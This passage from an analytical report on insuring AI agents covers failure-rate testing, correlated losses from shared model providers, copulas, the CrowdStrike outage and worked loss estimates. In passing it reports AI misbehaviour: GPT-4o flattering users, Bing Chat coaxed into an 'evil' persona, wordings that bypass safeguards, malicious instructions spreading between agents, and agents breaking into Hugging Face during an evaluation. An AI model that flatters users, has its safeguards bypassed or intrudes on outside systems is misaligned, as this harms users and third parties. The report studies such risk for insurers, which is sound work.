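The paper's formula uses the worst fifth of the actions, which is two of the ten, but the example uses only the migration. Averaging the migration with the code edit lowers R to 0.18, the chance of a claim to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. The example's alert rule stops the agent at an irreversible action if the chance of a claim is above 15%, so the migration would have gone ahead with this correction.

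The gate also suits some kinds of work better than others. A customer service agent can do harm by failing to act, for example by not cancelling a subscription when a customer asks. In a small trial on customer service tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the relationship can reverse, with failures occurring in the traces that contain little action.

### Why the dollar amounts prove little

In the paper's largest result, from 25,000 simulated tasks, a single price for all customers differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average. Basing prices on traces reduced that error to $569.

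These losses come from the paper's own simulator, which draws a failure probability for each task and then creates action scores by adding a little noise to that probability. The "true" loss is the same probability multiplied by an average severity chosen for the simulation, such as $501,000 for financial tasks and $24,300 for coding. The test therefore mostly measures how well the method recovers a number that the simulator put into the traces. A quarter of the tasks are financial, so an average error of $569 requires estimating their failure probability to within about half a percentage point, which no insurer is likely to manage with real customers.

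The method ranked failures with an AUC of 0.637 on 5,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of recorded runs by coding agents. A randomly chosen failed run had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls reached 0.676, but its scores are harder to explain to a customer or a claims adjuster.

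Even the 0.637 is a little puzzling, because the paper reports an AUC of only 0.548 for R alone, and converting R into a probability can't change the order of the traces. The higher figure must therefore use information beyond R, although the paper describes fitting only the two numbers in the conversion. Failing a coding task is also different from causing a loss, since many failed runs just leave a bug unfixed.

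Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but they were checking labels that were already filled in, which makes agreement more likely. The audit found the reasoning behind the loss fully convincing for 53.7% of the traces and partly convincing for the rest. It didn't compare any of the loss amounts with a real claim.

The last main result concerns stopping agents before they do damage. On 1,000 SWE-smith traces, the authors compared several rules for when to call in a reviewer:

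| Rule | Tasks reviewed | Expected shortfall, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Whenever the agent uses a dangerous type of tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Whenever a panel of AI models recommends it | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost of review | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last rule cuts expected shortfall by 72%, but that figure assumes that a review prevents a certain share of the loss. Nobody actually stopped an agent. The dollar amounts also depend on which customer profile the paper assigns to a trace. It assigns 41 of these coding runs to a financial firm profile with average assets of $250,000. The winning rule also has an advantage over the rule based on tool types, because it chooses tasks using the same loss estimates that are then used to judge it.

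The results are better evidence for how the policies rank. If every loss were twice as large, both pricing errors would double, and trace-based pricing would still have the smaller error. Reviewing the tasks with the largest potential losses should also still work better than reviewing every use of a certain tool, as long as the loss estimates rank the tasks roughly correctly. Xu and colleagues interpret their results the same way, and they limit the method to agents with fixed tasks and bounded permissions. They deal separately with shocks that hit all customers at once.

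### A simulated insurer

What happens when an insurer gets the failure rate wrong? Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, simulate this as part of a proposal for handling payments to agents. Under their standard, a customer's fee stays in escrow until the agent has done the job. If the agent also needs the customer's money, for example to exchange currency, the service provider can post collateral and an insurer can cover the rest. One of the co-authors founded T54 Labs, the startup that distributes the standard, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*

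The simulation has 5,000 jobs with a median value of about $55 and an average failure probability of 15%. The insurer charges its estimate of the expected payout plus a margin. Each customer uses 100 past jobs to make a separate, noisy estimate of the risk, and buys insurance if it looks worth the price.

When the insurer estimates risk perfectly and adds no margin, customers choose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their losses fall by 61%. With a 100% margin, they choose cover for 12.6% of jobs, and their losses fall by 24%. If the insurer misses every risky job, it estimates zero risk and charges nothing for cover. Customers then choose cover for 82% of jobs, and the insurer loses $67,483. Strong demand for AI insurance could therefore mean that insurers are charging too little.

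The insurer also loses $1,412 in the run with perfect estimates and no margin. This loss is due to chance, because the premium in that run is set equal to the expected payout. Hua and colleagues take the loss as a demonstration that insurers need a margin. Insurers do need one, but a chance loss doesn't demonstrate it.

None of this provides a failure rate for real agents. The 15% is an assumption, and the authors say they didn't try to match real rates. They see risk estimation, not the payment mechanism, as the bottleneck.

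### How consistently agents perform

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models, using two sets of tasks, and calculated twelve measures of reliability, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, even though accuracy rose considerably. The leading providers had similar results. Newer models have come out since, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed.

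To measure consistency, the researchers ran each task several times. An agent that succeeds in a share s of a task's runs gets a consistency score of (2s − 1)² on that task. Suppose two agents succeed 80% of the time. One succeeds in eight out of ten runs of every task and scores 0.36. The other always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. The second agent is easier to manage, because its deployer can find the tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

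Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when its tools return errors scores 0.75. Predictability depends on how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. A deployer could use that confidence to decide which tasks a person should check.

The safety score comes closest to a measure of loss. It equals 1 minus the product of the chance that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the violations, each rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters.

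Even so, the severity scale is far too narrow for estimating costs. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a mild violation in 4%. If a severe violation costs $5 million and a mild one $10,000 (invented amounts), the first agent's expected loss per task is 125 times the second's. An AI model judges whether a violation occurred, so its mistakes affect the score. The study also doesn't test attacks.

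### The rule of three

Costly failures are rare, so a tester may run thousands of tasks without seeing one. That doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If an agent fails with probability p on each task, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the rule of three. After 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000.

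| Failures in 3,000 tests | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 633 |
| 2 | 1 in 476 |

A rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 200 failures a year for deployer A. To show that its rate is no higher than 1 in 50,000, A would need 150,000 tests without a failure. At an invented $2 per test, this would cost $300,000, nearly four times its expected annual loss.

When failures are rare, a test of a few thousand tasks can hardly distinguish agents with very different failure rates. An agent that fails on average once in 50,000 tasks has a 94% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, and one that fails ten times as often still has a 55% chance.

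### When clean tests mean less

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but testers often run the same scenarios repeatedly. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 100 scenarios with 30 runs each. If the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, there are really only 100 tests, and the upper bound rises to about 1 in 33. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, a standard correction gives

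3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 194 effective tests,

and a bound of about 1 in 65. Consistency is good for a deployer, but it also means that repeating a test reveals less.

Using a second agent as a checker causes a similar problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together. If two agents each miss 1% of bad invoices and their errors are independent, 1 in 10,000 bad invoices will get past both. If the second agent misses 60% of the bad invoices that the first one missed, about 1 in 167 will get past both.

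Test tasks may also be easier than real ones. Suppose that 2% of a deployer's real tasks are unusual and that its agent fails on 1% of those but never on routine ones. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 5,000, but a test with only routine tasks would never produce a failure. If half the test tasks were unusual, the measured failure rate would be 1 in 200, or 25 times too high. Weighting corrects this, as it does for oversampled companies in a survey, but the tester needs to know how common each kind of task is in real work.

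Updates can make earlier results obsolete. Pan and colleagues recommend that deployers retest the affected parts whenever the model, instructions, tools or workflow change. If a provider replaces the model after 1,000 of 3,000 clean tests, the new version has passed only 2,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 667. The earlier tests probably still provide some information, but measuring how much requires comparing the two versions. Some standards for agents require new technical tests every quarter. Xu and colleagues suggest that insurance contracts state whether cover continues after a major model upgrade.

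A failure rate from a test applies to real use only if the human checks are the same in both. If staff catch 90% of an agent's errors and the deployer has one loss per 50,000 tasks, the agent makes one costly error per 5,000 tasks. A manager who removed the checks because of the good record would then have ten times as many losses. The opposite mistake is to test an agent without human review and assume it will fail as often in a company where staff approve every payment.

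### Using activity logs

Logs of real work avoid the problem of unrealistic tasks. They also record exposure, which incident reports usually lack. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get usage data from model providers, much as car insurers track driving. The data could include the number and type of tool calls, the model version and whether human approval steps happen as planned. An insurer could use this data to calculate a failure rate for a single deployer, which the public incident-to-usage index doesn't allow.

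The main weakness of activity logs is that they may not show that something went wrong. If A's agent runs 200,000 tasks in a year and nobody notices a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 67,000, provided A would notice every failure. If A would notice only 20% of failures, the year provides only as much evidence as 40,000 tasks with every failure noticed, and the bound rises to about 1 in 13,300.

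A could instead have staff carefully check a random sample of completed tasks, and the irreversibility score could greatly reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose only 4,000 of the 200,000 tasks include an action that is hard to reverse. If staff check 3,000 of those at random and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 for that group, or 1 in 50,000 across all tasks. Reaching the same bound by sampling from all the tasks would take 150,000 checks. This works only if the other 196,000 tasks can't cause a loss, so A should also check some tasks in which the agent failed to act when it should have.

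## Correlated losses across many deployments

Tests and activity logs can show how often one deployer's agent fails, but not how many deployers will have a failure in the same week. An insurer that can easily pay for a thousand failures spread over ten years might be ruined if they all happened on one day. Ordinary software has caused simultaneous losses of billions of dollars. There is no public record of deployed agents doing so, but many depend on the same few suppliers.

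### How losses spread

Many deployers can suffer losses at the same time when they share a supplier that fails, when their separate systems have the same weakness or face the same court ruling, or when their agents pass errors to one another. Trout and colleagues describe examples of each.

The shared supplier can be a model provider, a cloud company or the maker of a popular tool. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after many people found that it flattered users and reinforced delusions. A change like this can reach every agent that runs on the model. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Deployers that use different models may still share a cloud company, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud services that agents run on.

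Deployers with no supplier in common can still share a weakness. For example, attackers might find a single wording that bypasses many models' safeguards, or a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. So far, researchers have only demonstrated such attacks. Changes in the law have done more damage. A ruling that expands liability can raise the cost of claims against thousands of companies at once, and unexpected shifts in legal doctrine helped bring commercial liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

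Agents can also pass errors to one another. In early 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to play an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot drew on those posts in later conversations, which made the character easier to bring out. Purchasing agents that react to each other's prices could form a similar loop, as trading algorithms have done in flash crashes. Trout and colleagues know of no case where such a loop among agents lasted long or caused a catastrophic loss. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed an outsider, but they were all part of one company's evaluation.

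All three routes have caused losses outside AI. A shared supplier caused the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, legal changes caused the liability crisis, and the NotPetya malware of 2017 spread from computer to computer.

### Why insuring more deployers doesn't help

Suppose an insurer covers N deployers that all depend on one provider. In most years the provider has no serious failure, and the deployers' losses are independent, with a mean of m₀. With probability q, the provider has a failure that raises the mean to m₁ for every deployer. Xu and colleagues' result for the average loss per policy as N grows follows from the standard rule that the variance of this average equals its average variance within each kind of year plus the variance of its mean between the two kinds.

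When policies' losses are independent, high and low losses within a year partly cancel out. If each loss has variance v, the average of N losses has variance v/N, which approaches zero as N grows. Gomes relies on the same effect for software subscriptions, where the variability of total cost relative to its mean is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users.

Between years, nothing cancels. The overall mean is (1 − q)m₀ + qm₁, so an ordinary year lies q(m₁ − m₀) below it and a shock year lies (1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) above it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by their probabilities gives

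(1 − q) × q²(m₁ − m₀)² + q × (1 − q)²(m₁ − m₀)² = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)².

N doesn't appear in this expression, so it is the floor that the variance approaches however many policies the insurer sells.

Take an invented case in which q is 1%, the mean loss is $2,000 in an ordinary year and $200,000 in a shock year. The overall mean is 0.99 × $2,000 + 0.01 × $200,000 = $3,980. The standard deviation of the average loss approaches

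√(0.01 × 0.99) × $198,000 ≈ $19,700.

The table assumes that one policy's loss has a standard deviation of $50,000 both in years with a shock and in years without one. In the last column, each deployer has an independent 1% chance of a shock, instead of all deployers sharing the same shock.

| Policies | Standard deviation of the average loss, shared shock | Same, independent shocks |
|---|---|---|
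| 1 | $53,700 | $53,700 |
| 100 | $20,300 | $5,400 |
| 10,000 | $19,700 | $540 |

With 10,000 policies, the insurer pays about $20 million in an ordinary year and $2 billion in a shock year. This problem doesn't depend on heavy tails, because the insurer would still pay $2 billion if every deployer lost exactly $200,000 in a shock year.

Capital rules may not ensure that insurers can cover a correlated loss. If insurers must hold enough capital for a 1-in-200 year, a shock with a 1% annual chance requires them to hold about $2 billion. If the annual chance is 0.4%, the same rule requires only about $35 million, although the expected cost of the shock is still $8 million a year. Nobody can currently tell whether the chance of a major provider failure is 1% or 0.4%.

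### How concentrated the model market is

Trout and colleagues write that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments. Elsewhere in their report, the 80% is a share of the market for business access to models, a slightly different measure. An insurer would want to know the share of deployed agents that rely on the three providers, but the report lists that among the figures nobody systematically tracks, so the 80% serves as a proxy.

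The figure comes from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm. Aigazine lists the shares from that report, and Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) gives lower shares from a few months earlier. TechBriefly (2025) notes that the mid-year survey had 150 respondents and that Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic, which ranked first. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, published a very different split.

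| Source | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | 77% |
| Menlo's 2025 report, via Aigazine | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% |
| Langfuse, September 2025 | 7% | 55% | 13% | 76% |

Three companies have about three-quarters of the market or more in every source, but the sources differ on which one is largest. The three companies' combined share fell from 90% in October 2024 to 76% a year later in Langfuse's data, but rose during 2025 in Menlo's. All these figures are close to a year old or older.

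The combined share matters only if all three providers fail together. If they fail independently, the sizes of the individual shares matter more. With many policies, the variance of the average loss is then the common-shock result multiplied by the sum of the squared market shares. For Menlo's later figures, the sum is

0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21² ≈ 0.28,

ignoring the small providers. With the same invented losses and a 1% chance of failure at each provider, the standard deviation falls from $19,700 to about $10,400. For Langfuse's figures it is about $11,300, although the three companies have a smaller combined share, because one of them has more than half the market. An insurer should therefore track its exposure to each provider separately.

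An estimate of correlated losses has to identify the model underlying each product. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that switching vendors may change nothing if both vendors use the same underlying model. The paper is about insurers' own use of AI, which is another source of correlation. If several insurers use one model to read claims files, and it mistakes a threat of legal action for a lawsuit already under way, they could all misjudge their liabilities at the same time.

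### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The calculation for three separate providers assumes that their models fail independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two large sets of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

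Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because question writers usually include a tempting wrong answer that people who don't know the right one would often choose too. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a typical step up in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. On the second, the shared developer mattered more. A deployer that replaces one leading model with another may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

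The researchers also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. This shows that if the models share a bias, applicants can't escape it by applying to another company, but it doesn't show that the models made mistakes. Twenty perfect recruiters with the same job description would also all reject the same 75%.

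Accuracy can cancel out the benefit of diversity. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. In one test, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If both models are wrong 20% of the time (an illustrative rate), using models from different families reduces the chance that both are wrong on the same claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family is wrong 25% of the time, that chance rises to 9.5%.

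The measured effect was similarly small. Pairs of models from the same family both accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second method of reading the models' judgements, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for pairs from the same family. The study used 15 models with published weights, so leading commercial models may behave differently.

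Shared mistakes cause simultaneous losses only when deployers give their agents similar work at about the same time. If every model misreads a new tax rule, thousands of companies could file wrong returns in the same month. If the models all misread an obscure contract clause instead, the losses will arrive one by one as the clause comes up.

### Backups, model families and fast patches

Trout and colleagues give several reasons a failure at one provider might do limited damage. They write that most application developers keep a backup with another provider ready to take over, though they cite no survey for this. Providers also run several model families that fail in different ways, and they replace much of their technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to cause harm.

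Backups should work well against outages, which are routine. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 severe incidents in services that run large language models and recommends automatic switching to a backup as one way to recover quickly. If 70% of the deployers in the invented example have a backup that keeps their loss at $2,000, the mean loss in a shock year falls from $200,000 to $61,400. The standard deviation of the average then approaches $5,900 instead of $19,700.

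A backup is less useful when the model still responds but does the wrong thing. An agent that starts approving false invoices after an update won't trigger a switch to the backup, because it still appears to be running, and the money is gone by the time someone notices. The backup can also fail under load if thousands of deployers switch to it within minutes. Trout and colleagues accept that most current arrangements manage load for single organisations and would do little to contain harmful behaviour that spreads between agents. They add that model providers don't yet have the cloud companies' record of reliability.

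Fast patching also adds risk, because every patch is another change that can go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each update has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious failure. A provider that updates its model four times a year would have about a 0.4% chance of at least one such failure that year, compared with about 5% for a provider that updates weekly. The weekly updates would probably still be worthwhile if they removed dangerous flaws quickly, and a provider can reduce the risk by releasing each update to a few customers first. A shared model also has the advantage that one correction can protect everyone who uses it.

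The evidence supports these defences for short outages, but it is much weaker for faults that cause agents to take harmful actions, and those faults could be more expensive.

### What copulas and contagion models add

The common-shock model treats a provider failure as all or nothing. Real dependence is more varied, since two agents with the same model and tools are more likely to fail together than two that share only a cloud company. Actuaries often represent this dependence with a copula, a formula that combines separate loss distributions into a joint one. They model each deployer's losses, then choose a copula that determines how often large losses coincide.

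The Gaussian copula gives each deployer a hidden score drawn from correlated bell curves, and a deployer has a loss when its score falls below a threshold. The model is easy to fit because it needs only the correlation between each pair of deployers. But it makes the most extreme outcomes almost independent, so it can understate the chance that every deployer has a loss at once.

Chen (2026) tests this with AI models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%, and a Clayton copula, which allows extreme outcomes to coincide, predicted 2.6%. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so both predictions look too low. A few of the problems might have faulty answer keys, which would make every model fail together, but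 Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models in a group fail together.

For example, suppose each of three agents fails half the time. If their failures are independent, each pair fails together 25% of the time, and all three fail together 12.5% of the time. Now suppose that either exactly one agent fails or all three do, with the four possible outcomes equally likely. Each pair still fails together 25% of the time, but all three now fail together 25% of the time too. An insurer that looked only at pairs of customers couldn't tell these cases apart.

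Contagion models describe how a failure spreads from one system to another. The analyst maps which agents exchange messages, data or money, and estimates the chance that an affected agent passes the problem on. If each affected agent passes a malicious instruction to 0.8 others on average (again an invented figure), an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. At 0.95, the average is 20. At 1 or more, the average has no such limit, and the instruction can spread through much of the network.

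Unlike a copula, a contagion model lets the analyst estimate how much a faster response would save. For example, filters that block malicious messages between companies reduce the number of agents that each affected agent reaches. But the model needs a map of connections between agents, and Trout and colleagues say nobody is systematically making one. For now, a contagion model of the agent economy would mostly reflect the analyst's guesses.

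### The cost of CrowdStrike and NotPetya

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The outage grounded planes and closed businesses, and is probably the best precedent for a bad update to a widely used AI model. Within two weeks, several firms had estimated the cost.

| Estimate by | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Direct losses of the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft | $5.4 billion |
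| Parametrix | The part of those losses that cyber insurance covers | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| CyberCube | Insured losses across the cyber insurance market | $400 million to $1.5 billion |

Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) reports that Parametrix attributed the gap between total and insured losses to high deductibles and low policy limits at many of these companies. Gorelick (2024) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage to be uninsured.

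The insured estimates cover different groups of companies, even though the figures are similar. CyberCube's range covers claims from the whole market, while the $5.4 billion figure covers losses at the largest American companies, so dividing one by the other, which gives 7% to 28%, would not produce a reliable insured share. CIO Dive reports that CyberCube's figure could make the outage the worst single loss in about 20 years of cyber insurance.

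The total is also incomplete. According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, it includes only lost revenue and extra expenses, which came to $1.94 billion for healthcare companies, $1.15 billion for financial companies and $0.86 billion for airlines. It leaves out losses to smaller companies, foreign companies, and passengers who missed a wedding or a job interview. S&P Global notes that the effects also reached companies that didn't use CrowdStrike but relied on suppliers that did. On the other hand, lost revenue overstates lost profit, and some customers will have bought the same thing a few days later.

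Parametrix's average loss of $44 million per company presumably covers only the companies the outage affected. The $5.4 billion total implies about 123 companies at that average, while all the companies in the Fortune 500 would bring the total to about $22 billion. Airlines lost $143 million each on average and manufacturers $6 million, so the cost depended heavily on how quickly a business has to stop operating when its computers fail.

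Policies other than cyber insurance may also have covered some losses. The law firm Reed Smith pointed out that general liability policies could cover lawsuits from third parties, and directors' liability policies could cover government investigations.

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware got into companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread across their networks and destroyed data. A White House assessment put the total damage at about $10 billion. That is nearly twice Parametrix's estimate for CrowdStrike, but it covers companies worldwide and Parametrix's estimate is narrower, so the two totals don't show which event was worse. The insured losses are hard to separate because companies claimed under policies that never mentioned cyber events. Leung and colleagues trace the idea of such unstated coverage, known as "silent cyber", to NotPetya. Lloyd's later required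 insurers to state whether certain property business covered cyber losses.

The CrowdStrike outage and the NotPetya attack correspond to different kinds of agent failure. If a provider's model goes offline, deployers lose income until it returns, as most CrowdStrike victims did during the outage. If a faulty model deletes records or sends money, the damage remains after the provider fixes the model, as it did with NotPetya.

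### Catastrophe scenarios with dollar figures

Insurers pay for detailed scenarios to estimate what a catastrophe would cost before one happens. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published one in 2014 about malicious code hidden in software, and another with Lloyd's in 2015 about a cyber attack on the American power grid. Trout and colleagues cite both for the claim that a cyber catastrophe could put trillions of dollars of GDP at risk in North America and Europe.

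GDP at risk is the total shortfall in economic output over five years, compared with a forecast in which the event doesn't happen. It differs from both the direct damage and the amount insurers would pay. For example, if a hypothetical $50 trillion economy produced 1% less than forecast each year for five years, the shortfall would be $2.5 trillion, even if repairs cost only a small part of that.

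Henderson and colleagues extrapolate from cyber claims that an event causing $100 billion to $250 billion in losses would occur about once every 206 years. That averages $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion a year, a small share of the roughly $16 billion that cyber insurers collect in premiums each year. But the loss would come all at once and would be at least six times a full year's premiums.

Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars. In their account, companies would stop using AI, and insurers would add to the damage by suddenly withdrawing cover. Their main precedent is the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, after which insurers excluded terrorism, airlines couldn't fly without the cover their loans required, and construction projects stopped.

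The 2001 precedent supports the mechanism better than it supports the size of the loss in the AI scenario. Trout and colleagues put the direct loss of life and property in 2001 at $56 billion in today's money, and the total cost, including lost output, at about $150 billion. That total is less than three times the direct loss, whereas their AI scenario implies a multiple of at least 20. A larger multiple is possible because AI investment now accounts for a lot of American growth, but no model in the scenario shows how $100 billion becomes several trillion. Trout and colleagues themselves call for proper AI scenarios that define the event and estimate the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years.

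A scenario with invented figures can show which facts matter. Suppose 40% of 50,000 deployers rely on one provider, and 30% of those have no working backup when a faulty update arrives. If each of these 6,000 companies loses $200,000, the total is $1.2 billion. If half of them have insurance that covers the event, with a $50,000 deductible and a limit high enough to cover the rest, insurers pay $450 million. The total loss would double if 60% had no working backup, so a survey that tested deployers' backups would probably improve the estimate more than a better formula.

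### Why insurers exclude provider failures

Insurers currently control this risk mainly by refusing to cover part of it. Infosecurity Magazine quotes an executive at the insurance broker Aon as saying that the industry can absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. Leung and colleagues identify the executive as Kevin Kalinich, who is also a co-author of Trout's report.

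A single $400 million claim is easier for an insurer to plan for than 10,000 claims of $40,000 each, although the total is the same. With one customer, the policy limit tells the insurer the most it can lose, and it can pass part of that loss to reinsurers. When many customers share a provider, the loss depends on how many of them use the same model, which the insurer often doesn't know. At $200,000 each, 10,000 claims would total $2 billion. Reinsurers may not help much, because they cover many insurers whose customers all use that provider.

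Covering the shock would also be expensive. In the earlier example, the insurer needs nearly $2 billion of capital in addition to its premiums. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost is about $15,700 per policy, nearly four times the expected loss of $3,980. Many deployers would refuse to pay that, and one bad update could bankrupt an insurer that left the charge out.

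Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now. These failures include outages, defects that affect many users, and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Policy limits for AI are also low, mostly in the tens of millions of dollars. Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few model providers the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI, because insurers already know how to deal with the other problems, such as intentional wrongdoing.

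Excluding hallucinations from insurance cover seems too broad. If an agent invents a discount for one customer, that loss is unrelated to anyone else's, so excluding it removes ordinary cover without protecting the insurer from a common shock. Many agent errors start with something the model got wrong, so a broad exclusion could leave the deployer with little cover. Some insurers instead exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once, which addresses correlated losses more directly.

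Even a narrow exclusion can be hard to apply. When an agent pays the wrong supplier, the cause might be the model, the deployer's instructions or bad data. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators rerun the same request on the model without the deployer's software, and check the instructions and data separately. This requires detailed logs, without which the insurer and the deployer would probably argue about the cause in court.

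The policy also has to define what counts as one loss. Suppose a faulty update makes a deployer's agent send 1,000 wrong payments of $2,000 each, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $5 million limit. If each payment is a separate loss, every one falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If all the payments caused by the update count as one loss, the insurer pays $1.95 million. Billions of dollars in claims depended on similar wording after the 2001 attacks, when insurers disputed whether the destruction of the two World Trade Center towers was one event or two.

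An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the loss with deployers and the people their agents harm. Trout and colleagues discuss sharing the largest losses in layers, as the United States does for nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, nuclear companies collectively cover about the next $13 billion, and the government deals with the rest. For AI, the model providers could fund the middle layer, which would give them a reason to check one another's safety practices.

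## Building a loss distribution for a deployed agent

A deployer can combine its own test results with assumptions from cyber insurance to estimate how much its agent's failures might cost in a year. In this example, which uses only invented inputs, a hypothetical company's agent changes customer accounts, mostly by correcting details, issuing refunds and moving prepaid credit.

### From tasks to losses

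The agent runs 200,000 tasks a year. Before launch it completed 3,000 test tasks without a harmful error, meaning one that would cost somebody money if nobody caught it. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its error rate is 1 in 1,000. The company also has controls, such as refund limits and staff who approve unusual changes. To measure them, it planted 500 errors in a copy of the system, and the controls caught 490, or 98%. The company can therefore expect up to

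200,000 × 1/1,000 × 2% = 4 losses a year.

If 19 in 20 losses cost $10,000 each and 1 in 20 costs more than $100,000, four losses a year would include, on average, 3.8 ordinary losses and 0.2 large ones, or one large loss every five years.

The calculation assumes that the controls catch expensive errors as often as cheap ones. If the controls caught only 90% of the errors that could cost more than $100,000, the company would have a large loss every year. The planted errors should therefore include many expensive ones.

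### The tail

The company has no large losses of its own yet, so it has to borrow a tail index. Cyber studies disagree about the index and nobody has measured it for agents, so the company tries three values. With a Pareto tail, the average number of years between losses above x is

1 / [0.2 × ($100,000/x)^a].

| Tail index a | Loss above $1 million | Loss above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Once in 50 years | Once in 500 years |
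| 1.3 | Once in 100 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| 1.6 | Once in 200 years | Once in 7,900 years |

A once-in-100-years loss has about a 1% chance of happening in any given year, including the first. Total losses in a year will exceed $1 million slightly more often than a single loss will, because several smaller losses can add up to that amount.

### A cap and a common shock

An agent's direct losses can't exceed the value of the assets it can access. If it has access to 25,000 accounts with an average of $200 in credit, the most it can lose directly is $5 million. Capping the loss distribution at this amount also makes its mean finite at every tail index. Similarly, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) fitted a Pareto model to the costs of nuclear accidents and found that the expected damage is infinite unless one limits the maximum.

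For a cap C and a threshold m of $100,000, the average large loss is

m + m/(a − 1) × [1 − (m/C)^(a − 1)],

or m × [1 + ln(C/m)] when a is exactly 1.

| Tail index | Average large loss, no cap | Average large loss, $5 million cap | Mean annual loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Infinite | $491,000 | $136,000 |
| 1.3 | $433,000 | $330,000 | $104,000 |
| 1.6 | $267,000 | $251,000 | $88,000 |

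The last column includes $38,000 for ordinary losses. The cap applies only to money in the accounts. If the agent can also see customers' personal data, a lawsuit over a leak could cost more than $5 million, and the company would have to model that separately.

The company also needs to allow for a common shock. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update to the provider's model makes the agent give away the credit in 10,000 accounts, and that the controls miss the errors because they run on the same model. The loss would be $2 million. This adds $20,000 to the mean annual loss and doubles the frequency of losses above $1 million, from once in 100 years to once in 50. Its tests can't reveal this risk, because the company ran them on the version before the update.

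With a tail index of 1.3, the finished distribution looks like this:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Median annual loss | $40,000 |
| Mean annual loss | $124,000 |
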